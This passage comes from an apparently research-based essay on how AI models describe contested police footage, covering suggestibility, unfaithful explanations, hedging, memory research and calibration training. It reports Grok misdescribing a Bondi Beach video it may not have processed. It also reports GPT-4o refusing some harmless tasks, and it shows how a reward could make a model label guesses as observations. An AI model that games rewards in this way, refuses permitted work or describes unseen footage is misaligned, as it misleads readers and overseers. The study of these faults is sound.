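The differences between kinds of question are more likely to last. Under pressure, the models gave up 9.6% of their correct answers about where something was and 22.5% of those about what would happen next. They also gave up correct answers about causes at a high rate. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026), persuasive false text misled models most on questions about actions, timing and general knowledge, and least on recognising objects, though it often misled them there too. So the claims that go furthest beyond the picture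 are the easiest for a user to change. A police officer and the man's brother could upload the same clip and receive the same account of the hand movement but opposite accounts of the motive.

A question that assumes something false can mislead a model even without any pressure. *Describe, Don't Ask* (2026) gives the example of asking about a bicycle when the picture contains a scooter. Models trained on questions about things that were always in the picture described the nonexistent bicycle. A model trained to describe pictures identified the scooter, then rejected the question.

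This complicates the New Jersey courts' preference for focused questions, since "What is he holding?" may lead a model to supply an object. It would be safer to ask for a plain description first and then ask "Is anything visible in his hand at 0:20?", which the model can answer with no.

A misleading statement can also be in the recording itself, and models seem to be worse at resisting it there. One clip in *Audio Hallucination Attacks* (2026) contains no car horn but begins with a woman asking whether one has just sounded. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro when the horn could be heard, and it answered from 0:08 to 0:12. In the tests, false statements in the audio misled models considerably more often than false statements in the user's text.

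The false time range is the most worrying part of that answer because it makes an invented sound look like a careful observation to a reader who has only the text.

Two examples from *C³PO* (2026) are closer to police work. In one, a voice says that a rider fell because the board snapped. The picture shows that the board didn't snap, but the model still gave that as the cause. In the other, a model was asked whether footage supported a log entry about a container of sauce going into a fridge. The video showed a person taking something out, but the model answered that it matched the log. A supervisor might well use a model to check whether a recording supports an officer's report, and a model that leans towards agreement would approve reports it should have questioned.

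In the invented clip, the shout could change what the model reports about the picture. A developer can test for this by running the model on the frames alone, then with the sound. If the model reports a gun in the man's hand only when the sound is included, that detail came from the shout.

### What a model's explanation is worth

The simplest way to find out what a model relied on is to ask it. This works only if the model's explanation is faithful, meaning it matches what produced the answer. An explanation can be faithful even if the recording doesn't support it.

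The evidence on this is mostly discouraging. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) studies models whose written reasoning includes visual steps, and reports that altering those steps hardly changed the answers, while altering the text changed them a lot. The models largely ignored the visual steps, even though these looked like evidence. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) points out that models can reach correct answers through descriptions that the image doesn't support, so marking only the final answer would miss the problem.

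*When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) found that people followed the rules they gave for their own judgments, while models did not. It also cites earlier work in which models rarely mentioned when something in an image had biased them, though they mentioned biasing text more often. If that holds for footage, a model biased by a dark street or a hooded jacket is unlikely to mention it.

A model's conclusion can differ sharply from the facts it reports. *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (2024) tested GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet on frames from 928 videos recorded by Amazon's Ring home cameras. The models had to say whether a crime was happening and, separately, whether someone should call the police. Human annotators had found a theft or break-in in 39.4% of the videos. Gemini never said that a crime was happening, and GPT-4 said so in 0.5% of the cases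 where it answered. Yet Gemini recommended calling the police about 45% of the time and GPT-4 20%.

Gemini and Claude recommended calling the police for around 40% of the videos in which the annotators had found no crime. When there was a crime, Gemini recommended calling more often in mostly white neighbourhoods, although nobody had told it where the cameras were. These models are more than two years old, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones. But the experiment is a good reason to compare a model's answers to related questions instead of trusting any one explanation.

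Source tags can be useful even when a model's explanations are unfaithful. A tag such as "picture, 0:20" can mean either that the frame at 0:20 produced the claim or that the frame supports it. Anyone with the footage can check whether the frame supports the claim, but confirming that it produced the claim would require examining the model's internal workings. If a developer defines tags by support, the model therefore doesn't need insight into itself. But a lucky guess and a real observation will then carry the same tag, and a model that guessed correctly about one clip may guess wrongly about the next.

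### A palm tree at Bondi Beach

In December 2025 two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney, and a widely shared video showed a bystander, Ahmed al-Ahmed, wrestling a gun from one of them. Gizmodo reported that when some X users asked Grok, the site's chatbot, about the video, Grok described it as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree, possibly to trim it, and suggested that it might be staged. Grok also mistook footage of police exchanging fire with the attackers for footage of a cyclone earlier that year.

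It isn't clear whether Grok misperceived these videos or answered from other posts without processing the frames. Better perception would fix the first problem, but the second needs a rule that a model must not describe a video it hasn't processed. Users couldn't tell which had happened, because the replies read like descriptions of the footage either way. The hedge made things worse because it cast doubt on a real event rather than on Grok's account of it.

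### Where AI agreed with human coders

Some studies of police footage have had better results. In Virginia Beach, researchers randomly assigned officers to receive de-escalation training either immediately or a year later. Human coders then watched hundreds of body-camera clips and found that trained officers were less likely to keep repeating commands and more likely to try to start a personal conversation. They also seemed somewhat more empathetic. *Artificial intelligence in police research* analysed the same footage with TrustStat, a commercial program that analyses speech and video, without giving it data on which officers had been trained. The trained officers scored higher for respect, calmness and tone, which supported the same overall conclusion that the training had worked.

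It did not reproduce the findings about specific behaviours, showing no significant difference in repeated commands, conversation or empathy. Its scores were somewhat related to what the coders had recorded. Officers who repeated commands received lower ratings for respect, with a correlation of −0.38, so one measure accounts for about 14% of the variation in the other (0.38²).

A weak connection can be enough for a trial, because errors in individual clips tend to cancel out when researchers average over hundreds of them, but that doesn't help with a description of one shooting. The program also did best on impressions such as calmness, which are inferences about a person, while a narrator of contested footage needs it to get the repeated command right.

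Polis Solutions, which makes TrustStat, also designed the training. It refused to explain how the program calculates its scores, citing trade secrets. The researchers recommend such tools only for a first pass, to find patterns that deserve a closer look. Russakovsky, who has a similar use in mind, told Princeton Engineering that AI could cut the time needed to review footage a hundredfold or more, provided a person always remains involved. For that purpose, a model can be wrong fairly often, because a false alarm takes someone a minute to check. A missed event is more serious, since nobody may ever watch that part of the recording.

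## Whether readers take in hedges, attributions and warnings

Keeping a person involved is a safeguard only if that person treats "he may have had a gun" differently from "he had a gun". Researchers have mostly used medical questions and trivia to test how people respond to an AI's hedges, and have recorded what people did within a minute or two of reading. Older experiments on witnesses and unclear recordings are closer to contested footage, because they measured what people later believed they had seen or heard.

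### "I'm not sure, but"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions. Some worked without AI. The rest saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. One group saw no hedged answers. For two other groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers were hedged, with a first-person phrase ("I'm not sure, but") for one group and an impersonal phrase ("It's not clear, but") for the other.

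Participants agreed with the AI 80.9% of the time when it never hedged and 74.8% of the time when it used first-person hedges, which also raised their accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. People without the AI scored 74.2%, so first-person hedges mostly offset the harm from using a system that was wrong half the time.

The table shows how often participants answered correctly, depending on whether the AI was right.

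| What participants saw | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

When the AI was wrong but used a first-person hedge, nearly half of participants' answers still matched its mistake. Every hedge also led people to reject some correct answers. An impersonal hedge lowered participants' accuracy by 11.7 points when the AI was right and raised it by 15.2 when the AI was wrong, so it helped overall only if the hedged answers were right less than about 57% of the time (15.2 ÷ 26.9). For first-person hedges, the break-even point was about 74%. These rough figures come from an exploratory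 analysis of eight questions, but they are a good argument against hedging claims that are nearly always true, such as "the man falls".

Participants who saw first-person hedges were also more likely to blame the uncertainty on the AI's own limitations (20.7%, against 7.4% for impersonal hedges). A narrator can use this difference to show where the doubt comes from. "The picture is too dark to show what the object is" correctly attributes the doubt to the recording, while "I received only one frame a second" attributes it to the model. Companies may have a worse reason to prefer impersonal hedges, since first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system again.

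### Doubt without a better answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was correct. Participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations would rate a right answer higher than a wrong one about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities would be higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that their explanations did not convey.

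Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. Explaining every doubt makes a narration longer, so it may have the same effect.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose hedges matched its internal confidence, by keeping only the responses where the two agreed. People's confidence became more accurate, but their own answers did not improve, because most of them knew too little about the subject to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Someone who has only an AI's text about a shooting is in the same position. A blind user can learn from a hedge to distrust the word "gun" but cannot find out what the object was, whereas a reader with the footage can look.

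How much people rely on an answer depends heavily on the phrase that introduces it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 4% of answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those beginning "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The plain "I would answer it's" also scored 68%, so adding "pretty sure" was associated with less reliance, where a writer might expect more. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 answers per phrase, so small differences may be due to chance, but the overall range is too wide for that.

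Newer work supports the view that hedges affect people's trust in a model more than they improve people's judgment. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedging lowered acceptance without improving accuracy. It also cites evidence that people give more weight to how often a system has been right than to how confident it sounds. But most people who ask a chatbot about a shooting never learn whether its answer was right.

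### Marks, links and disclaimers

The source tags proposed earlier would put a mark beside each claim. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty marks on single words, on the relations within an answer, and on the answer as a whole. Marks on words made people agree with the AI more but did not make them better at detecting errors. Marks on relations made people click fewer links and run fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the marks instead. A reader might similarly take a tag such as "picture, 0:20" as proof that somebody has already checked the frame.

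The evidence on citations is mixed. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI cited sources, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations raised trust even when they gave weak support. These findings could both be true if some readers open the source and others only notice that there is one. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants clicked a link on about a third of the questions but said they had read the linked sources on about two-thirds. One participant assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title matched it. A box in which an officer declares that he has compared a draft with the footage deserves some of the same suspicion.

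General warnings do little. The review of AI advisors describes a test in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities in pictures. Some saw a permanent disclaimer, some saw doubtful words highlighted, and some received advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each method reduced overreliance on the advice in some versions of the test, but in general none made people better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad. Some people became more confident after making a poor choice. Like the indirect advice in this test, a description that lists a hand at a waist, a shout and a dark object implies an answer without stating it.

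In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), some participants given fact-checking tools checked every answer, while others never did. Participants also agreed more with a chatbot's wrong answers when its tone was warm. People who knew more about chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong, which suggests that training reviewers may help more than adding another label.

None of these participants was a police officer, juror or editor working on an AI draft. The officers in the Carnegie Mellon exercise were explicitly told to correct reports, which is a stronger prompt to look for errors than a disclaimer, but they still missed a false statement about a knife.

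### "Smashed" and "hit"

Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer ran the best-known experiments on how a word can change what people report from a film. In the first, described in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), 45 students watched seven films of car crashes and estimated the cars' speed. The question was the same except for its verb, and nine students got each verb.

| Verb in the question | Average estimate (mph) |
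|---|---|
| Contacted | 31.8 |
| Hit | 34.0 |
| Bumped | 38.1 |
| Collided | 39.3 |
| Smashed | 40.8 |

Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds. Students' estimates averaged 37.7 mph for a crash at 20 mph and 36.1 mph for one at 40 mph, so the verb affected the estimates more than the real speed did.

In the second experiment, 150 students watched the same film of a car crash. Fifty then answered a question about the cars' speed that used the word "smashed", fifty answered one that used "hit", and fifty were not asked about speed. A week later, all of them were asked whether they had seen broken glass. The film contained none, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of those not asked about speed.

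Later researchers have struggled to repeat the result about speed. Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024), in *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, showed a crash video to 1,204 people online and found no overall effect, even when they compared "smashed" with "contacted". They also list failures going back to 1978. The result about broken glass is also less clear than textbooks suggest. In *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope*, Rolf Zwaan, who is preparing a replication in about 20 languages, reports that Loftus now recalls that the students may have heard glass breaking. If so, some of them may have remembered a sound as something they saw, which is the kind of mistake a source tag is meant to prevent.

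The evidence that false information changes what witnesses report is much stronger than the evidence that a loaded verb does. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* combines 480 studies of 59,079 people who saw an event and then received misleading details about it. On average, the details lowered accuracy by 0.735 standard deviations, a substantial effect, though it varied widely between studies. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, misled people about a traffic sign through statements from supposed fellow witnesses. The effect shrank but did not disappear when participants bet points on their answers, so people were not only telling experimenters what the experimenters seemed to want.

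For a narrator, this makes "he had a gun" more dangerous than "he lunged". Choosing neutral verbs is still sensible, but a developer with limited time should first stop the model from adding objects and actions that aren't in the recording.

### Keeping the claim and losing its source

Loftus and Palmer suggested that people combine what they perceived and what they were told afterwards into one memory, and that over time they may be unable to tell which detail came from where. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, developed a general account of how people judge where a memory came from. People work out the source when they recall the memory, because it isn't stored with a label. They use clues such as how much visual detail the memory has and whether they remember thinking it through.

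Readers can remember a claim after forgetting its qualifiers, perhaps because the claim is easier to picture. "He may have been reaching for a gun" leads most readers to imagine a man's hand moving to his waistband for a weapon, but they can't picture "may have been". A week later they remember the scene, and its visual detail makes it feel like something the video showed. A confidence level in a separate column is even easier to forget, because readers can remember the rest of the row without it.

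On this account, readers are more likely to retain a source if it is part of the scene. Someone who reads "A voice shouts 'gun!'" imagines a shout, while someone who reads "He had a gun, according to a voice on the recording" imagines a gun and only then learns where the claim came from. This is a prediction from the theory, and the experiments described here did not test it on descriptions of video.

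### A phrase that nobody spoke

Helen Fraser, an Australian linguist, studies secret recordings that are too unclear to follow without help. Australian police often write a transcript for the jury, on the theory that officers who have listened many times know what was said. Fraser (2018), in *'Assisting' listeners to hear words that aren't there*, used a minute of audio from a murder trial. Earlier work had shown that the police transcript wrongly included the phrase "at the start we made a pact", which had helped to convict the speaker.

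Seventy-six people with good hearing first listened without help and typed what they heard. Almost all of them heard the word "money" at one point, but their versions otherwise had little in common. Fraser then asked 37 of them to listen for "Adelaide bank account", a phrase she had made up because it vaguely fitted the sounds. All 37 located it; 25 said they definitely heard it and 12 thought they did. Only one of the 76 had written it down beforehand. The other 39 listened for the police phrase, which fits the sounds badly, and 11 of them were persuaded they heard it where the police had placed it.

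The suggestion also affected other words. In a different part of the recording, 3% of listeners had originally heard "bank", but 37% of those who transcribed it again after reading about the bank account heard it.

A hedge and an attribution did not prevent this in a later experiment. *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming* (Fraser and Kinoshita, 2021) used a 1994 emergency call in which David Bain, a young New Zealander, reported finding his family dead. Years later, a police officer thought he heard "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing. Experts for both sides rejected his interpretation, the court cut those seconds from the recording, and the jury at the 2009 retrial acquitted Bain.

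None of the 50 students in the experiment heard the phrase unaided. The researchers then told them that "some people think they hear" it and asked whether the caller might have said it. About half accepted the suggestion, which was milder than those in most AI narrations because it didn't claim the words were there.

Reading an alternative first didn't stop students from accepting a later suggestion either. Most of those who first read "I can't breathe" accepted it, and about half of the same group then also accepted "I shot the prick". The share who heard no words fell from 38% to 12% over the three rounds, so a transcript that suggests any words for a noise makes people more likely to hear speech in it.

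Judges usually tell jurors to trust their own ears and use a transcript only as an aid. Fraser, Stevenson and Marks (2011), in *Interpretation of a Crisis Call*, tested something close to this by giving 190 people the evidence from the Bain case in stages. According to Fraser and Kinoshita's summary, many participants heard a false confession in the call after reading it and kept hearing it after learning that it was wrong, and it influenced their verdicts.

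These experiments used unclear sound, so they don't show that anyone would hear "gun" in a clear recording of "phone", but body cameras record plenty of unclear sound. If speech-recognition software transcribes a sentence where there was only silence, asking someone to confirm it by listening is a weak check unless they listen before reading the sentence. It also makes sense to have someone look at a dark shape on the ground before reading a description of it, though images may not work in quite the same way.

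### What an earlier account protects

Fraser's experiments are the best argument for asking people for their own version before they read the model's, but they also show the limits of doing so. All 76 of her listeners wrote their own version first, and 37 out of 37 still accepted the bank account. Writing first did preserve 76 independent versions, which together show that almost nobody heard the phrase unaided.

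The memory research is consistent with this. The students in Loftus and Palmer's experiments also described each crash before they answered any questions, and the verb in the question still swayed them. Across the fifty years of misinformation studies, testing people's memory first made no significant difference. Holmes and colleagues did find that people who wrote longer accounts were less swayed by the verb, but that result was exploratory and may only mean that attentive people write more.

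Asking people to describe what they saw can also do some harm. In *Registered Replication Report* (2014), a large repeat of an older study, people who described a bank robber 20 minutes after watching him on video were 16% less likely to pick him out later. If a user may have to identify a stranger, the model could ask what happened without asking what the stranger's face looked like.

In the misinformation studies, warnings given after the false information reduced its effect. A company that discovers an error in a narration should therefore tell its readers which detail was false. An obvious mistake in the text can't replace this warning. O'Donnell and Chan (2025) describe an experiment in which meeting a blatant falsehood was not enough to protect witnesses from subtler ones. Axon's flying squirrel may prove that an officer has read his draft, but it probably won't make him more suspicious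 of a plausible detail, such as a knife.

### What the four proposals gain and lose

This research most strongly supports reporting only what is perceptible, because a description can't suggest a gun to readers if it never mentions one. However, the description has to report the shout, which includes the word "gun", so readers may still remember a weapon even though the model never said there was one.

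Stating confidence works best for a reader who will decide something straight away and can check the doubtful point. The Bain experiment is a reason against one part of the earlier example, "It could be a gun or a phone", because naming two possibilities may lead a reader who then watches the clip to see one of them. "The object is too dark to identify" avoids this risk. The model can add the possibilities if the user won't watch the clip or has already watched it.

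Attribution needs to be in the same sentence as the claim, and a time stamp should open the clip at the relevant second so that readers can easily check it. Even then, "police say he had a gun" is the kind of suggestion that half the students accepted.

The case for declining is strongest when the user is a witness or is about to watch or listen to something unclear, and weaker for everyone else, especially people who can't see or hear the recording.

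### One clip, five groups

A direct test would use the one-week delay from the broken-glass experiment. Researchers would film a version of the invented clip with actors, so that they know the man dropped a phone. Four groups would read descriptions of equal length that all mention the shout, the bangs and the fall. A fifth group would watch the clip instead, as if a model had declined to describe it and referred them to the footage.

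| Group | What it reads about the hand and the object |
|---|---|
| Unmarked | He reaches for a gun, which drops to the ground |
| Perceptible only | His right hand goes to his waist; a dark object is later visible on the ground |
| Confidence | He was probably reaching for a gun, and the dark object on the ground may be that gun |
| Attribution | The picture shows his hand at his waist (0:20) and a dark object on the ground (0:31); only the voice mentions a gun (0:21) |
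| No description | Nothing; the group watches the clip |

Half of each group would answer questions the same day and the other half a week later. Testing the same people twice would require fewer participants, but the first test could refresh their memories. For each detail, participants would choose whether the recording showed it, a voice on the recording mentioned it, somebody concluded it, or it never came up. The main measure would be how many people say the recording showed a gun. The questions should also cover things the recording did show, such as the fall, because a style that made readers doubt everything would otherwise look like a success.

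If 30% of one group and 20% of another say they learned of a gun from the picture, the researchers need about 290 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference: (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ 0.1². Testing five groups at two times requires 2,900 people, or about 3,300 recruits if a fifth of the delayed half fail to return. The researchers should then repeat the test with other clips, including one where the man did have a gun.

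The comparison between the two days matters most. If the confidence group does well on the first day but a week later reports seeing a gun as often as the unmarked group, hedges protect only people who act at once, such as a detective deciding where to search, and not a juror or a prosecutor who makes a charging decision a month after reading the summary. If the attribution group still remembers after a week that the only evidence of a gun was a shout, developers would have a good reason to name the source in every sentence. If the people who read only perceptible details report a gun just as often as everyone else, the wording is not the main problem, and a model would have to state outright that no frame shows a gun.

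## Whether the behaviour can be trained

Wordings that protect readers are useful only if developers can get a model to use them. Instructions in a prompt help, but models follow limits on format more reliably than limits on content, so a developer who wants a model to mark inferences consistently probably has to train it to do so. The nearest precedents come from voice assistants, question answering and captioning.

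### Refusing to guess from a voice

OpenAI trained GPT-4o, a model that can listen and talk, to respect a similar distinction when answering questions about a speaker. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's report on the model's safety testing, defines ungrounded inferences as conclusions that the audio alone could not establish, such as the speaker's race, occupation, religious beliefs, intelligence or criminal history. Sensitive trait attribution covers conclusions that the audio plausibly could establish, such as an accent or nationality. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for ungrounded inferences and to hedge its answers about audible traits. For example, it should refuse to say how intelligent a speaker is, but it may say that "they sound like they have a British accent".

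An early version of GPT-4o responded correctly 60% of the time, and the released version 84%. This score combines refusals and hedged answers, so it doesn't show which caused the remaining failures. OpenAI reported separate scores for a related rule, under which the model should not identify people by their voices but may name the source of a famous quotation. Correct refusals rose from 83% to 98%, while correct answers to permitted requests rose from 70% to 83%, so the released model still got about one permitted request in six wrong.

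Outside tests found similar results. In *The Model Hears You* (2025), GPT-4o refused every direct request to infer a speaker's gender, across two scenarios and 43 synthetic voices. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) found that the model also occasionally refused harmless tasks. It seems to have learned to refuse more thoroughly than it learned to recognise when refusal was necessary. OpenAI's own tests also relied heavily on synthetic speech, and the company warned that they might miss the effects of background noise and people talking over each other, both common on body-camera recordings.

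OpenAI still lists this as a risk. Its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers a newer generation of voice models, and OpenAI again had testers try to make them identify speakers and sensitive traits.

The precedent shows that training can teach a model to treat supported and unsupported conclusions differently. But OpenAI sorted the conclusions by topic, so any conclusion about intelligence counts as ungrounded. Sorting by topic could work for the man's intention in the invented clip, since recordings rarely establish what someone meant to do, but it would not work for "he is holding a gun", which may be an observation in one recording and a guess in another.

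### Why ordinary training rewards a guess

Developers usually train and compare models on tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that says when it is unsure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found that nine of ten popular tests gave no credit for "I don't know".

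They propose deducting points for wrong answers, as some school examinations do. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses *c* points and "I don't know" scores 0. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its average score for answering is:

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *c* points and "I don't know" scores 0, the model should answer only if its probability of being right is greater than *c* ÷ (1 + *c*). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their own formula gives 3.

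Kalai and colleagues want the confidence threshold written into each question. This would suit narration, because one model could use a low threshold for a detective deciding where to search and a high one for a prosecution summary. If nobody states the threshold, the model has to infer how cautious the user wants it to be.

The scheme still only allows asserting something or abstaining, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores degrees of uncertainty. A narrator who thinks the man was probably shot should be able to earn credit for saying "probably".

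### Paying a model for accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning is a form of training in which a model writes several answers, a formula or another model scores each one, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model give a confidence *q* with each answer and changed the score to:

reward = correctness − (*q* − correctness)²

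Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is 90% confident scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong.

Under this formula, the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is *p* and the model's stated confidence is *q*, the squared term averages (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. The average reward is then *p*², which is highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right.

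Some other penalties that encourage honest confidence lack this second property. Damani and colleagues point out that a logarithmic penalty can make a model prefer a wrong answer. If its best answer has a 40% chance of being right, the model would average about −0.27 by giving it, but could score 0 by giving an answer it knew to be false and stating 0% confidence in it.

The researchers trained a small open model on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. They had removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions, and both from another third. The table gives accuracy and calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

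| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other subjects | Calibration error, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward almost eliminated the error in the model's confidence on familiar questions and lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar subjects, the model's confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average. Contested footage is more like the unfamiliar case, since any new recording may differ from the training recordings in lighting, camera and setting.

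Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, reduced this remaining error by also asking the model how sure it was of its reasoning. On unfamiliar subjects, a newer small model had a calibration error of 0.17, compared with 0.22 under Damani and colleagues' method. However, accuracy can fall further than the table suggests. Another model answered 59.5% of familiar mathematics questions correctly with the ordinary reward, 52.1% with the original calibration reward and 56.7% with Lee and Lee's version. All these models have seven or eight billion parameters, so the results are better evidence about the method than about what the leading models would do.

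### Confidence that ignores the description

A vision model can be wrong because it misread the picture or because it reasoned badly from what it saw. In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) trained models to give one confidence score for what they saw and another for their reasoning. Splitting the score made almost no difference until they added a separate training signal for vision. To produce that signal, they hid most of the image and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They assumed that a description based on the picture would change when most of it was hidden. They combined this with a measure of how undecided the model was between possible words.

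Average calibration error for the smallest model fell from 0.42 to 0.10. When the researchers removed the images but kept the questions, its average confidence was 22%, compared with 70% for the untrained model. This result is useful because a narrator should be much less confident about things it can't see.

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026, *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*) then found a problem with the same method. They replaced the model's written description of an image with a different one and measured whether the model's confidence changed. For the smallest model, confidence barely changed in about 40% of cases before the calibration training and in 82–90% afterwards. The increase was smaller for a larger model. Hiding everything the trained model had written, including its reasoning, made it more confident on most tests.

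The image was still available when Yang and colleagues changed the description, so a model that relied on the image and ignored a false description would also appear indifferent to the change. Ignoring the description might be sensible when answering a question, but it is a serious fault in a narrator, because readers get the description and will assume that the confidence applies to it.

A model can be well calibrated without using much of the evidence. If 40 of 100 clips with a dark object on the ground show a gun, a model that assigns every clip a 40% chance of showing one has a calibration error of zero, even if it never distinguishes one object from another. A better model might assign 70% to half the clips and 10% to the other half, and be right about both rates. Its calibration error is also zero, but its average squared error is 0.15, compared with 0.24 for the first model. Developers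 therefore need to measure whether confidence changes with the picture as well as whether it is right on average.

### Scoring a description claim by claim

A narration contains many claims, and a single score for the whole text doesn't show which were wrong. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) compares ways of scoring captions for still images. When an AI judge gave each caption one overall score, training reduced the number of false claims, but largely because the captions became shorter and left out important details. In the alternative method, the judge listed the differences between the model's caption and a reference caption, checked each one against the image, and recorded the type and severity of any error.

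The developer can then choose how to balance false claims against omissions. When all errors counted equally, captions averaged 2.18 false claims and 0.49 missing facts. Penalising severe errors twice as heavily as minor ones changed these figures to 1.32 and 0.92. For contested footage, a developer might set the penalties so that captions invent fewer weapons, even if they omit more details such as the colour of a car.

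Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar idea to video. One AI model splits a caption into claims, checks each against the video and matches the supported ones to a reference description. The reward depends on how accurate the claims are and how much of the reference they cover. An empty caption gets no credit for accuracy, even though it contains nothing false. The table shows how the choice of reward affected results on one benchmark.

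| Reward | Accuracy of reported events | Share of reference events covered |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 31.4% | 38.8% |
| One score for the whole caption | 36.5% | 38.4% |
| Accuracy of claims only | 43.1% | 34.6% |
| Coverage only | 36.4% | 39.9% |
| Accuracy and coverage | 48.2% | 36.3% |

One of the researchers' examples is close to what a careful narrator should do. In a cartoon clip, an ordinary model interpreted lines drawn around a sack as water spraying out, and wrote that SpongeBob was getting drenched. The trained model described the sack, the lines and a later reach towards it. It replaced an inferred cause with details a viewer could check, and its description was no shorter. This is only one example, and the researchers chose it, but it is consistent with the improvement in accuracy.

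The checker is the weak point. Human experts agreed with about 87% of the checker's labels in *ClaimDiff-RL*, so by their judgement roughly one in eight was wrong. If the checker mistakes a phone for a gun, training will reward the narrator for making the same mistake. A reference description can also distort the reward. Gao and colleagues gave supported details only half credit if the reference didn't mention them, so a reference that left out the man's empty hand would make the model less likely to report it. They also say they did not design or evaluate their captioner for surveillance or high-stakes decisions.

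### A reward for "he had a gun"

A reward for the claim "he had a gun" in the invented clip can combine these ideas. The figures are illustrative and use the earlier 40% estimate. A claim tagged as observed earns 1 point if true and loses 3 if false. A claim tagged as an inference loses the squared error of its stated confidence.

| What the model does | Score if he had a gun | Score if he did not | Average |
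|---|---|---|---|
| Tags the claim as observed | +1 | −3 | −1.4 |
| Tags it as an inference, at 40% | −0.36 | −0.16 | −0.24 |
| Omits it, with a penalty for omissions | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Omits it, with no penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average score is 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 for an observation and −(0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16) = −0.24 for an inference. The model scores best by stating the inference honestly if omissions are penalised. Otherwise it scores best by saying nothing, as it would for any uncertain inference, because a score based on squared error can't be above zero.

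The average penalty for an honest inference is at most 0.25, reached when the chance is 50%, so with any omission penalty above that, the model does better by stating the inference than by leaving it out. But if the omission penalty applied to every possible claim, the model would mention guns, knives and grenades in every description. The penalty should apply only to a list of questions that matter to the dispute, and people from both sides should help write that list. A developer might also drop the penalty for users who are about to watch the clip, since naming a weapon could affect what they see.

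A more serious flaw is that this reward depends only on whether a claim is true, so it teaches a model to present its safer guesses as things it saw. For example, "An officer fired" may be 95% likely even though the shooter never appears in the picture. That claim scores about −0.05 if the model tags it as an inference, but averages 0.95 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.8 if the model tags it as observed. The model scores higher by mislabelling any inference it thinks is more than about 70% likely.

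To fix this, the developer should score an observation tag on whether the recording shows the claim, and an inference tag on whether the claim is true. Tagging "He had a gun" as observed would then lose 3 points even if police later found a gun. Tagging "An officer fired" as observed would also lose 3 points, so the model would do better to tag it as an inference.

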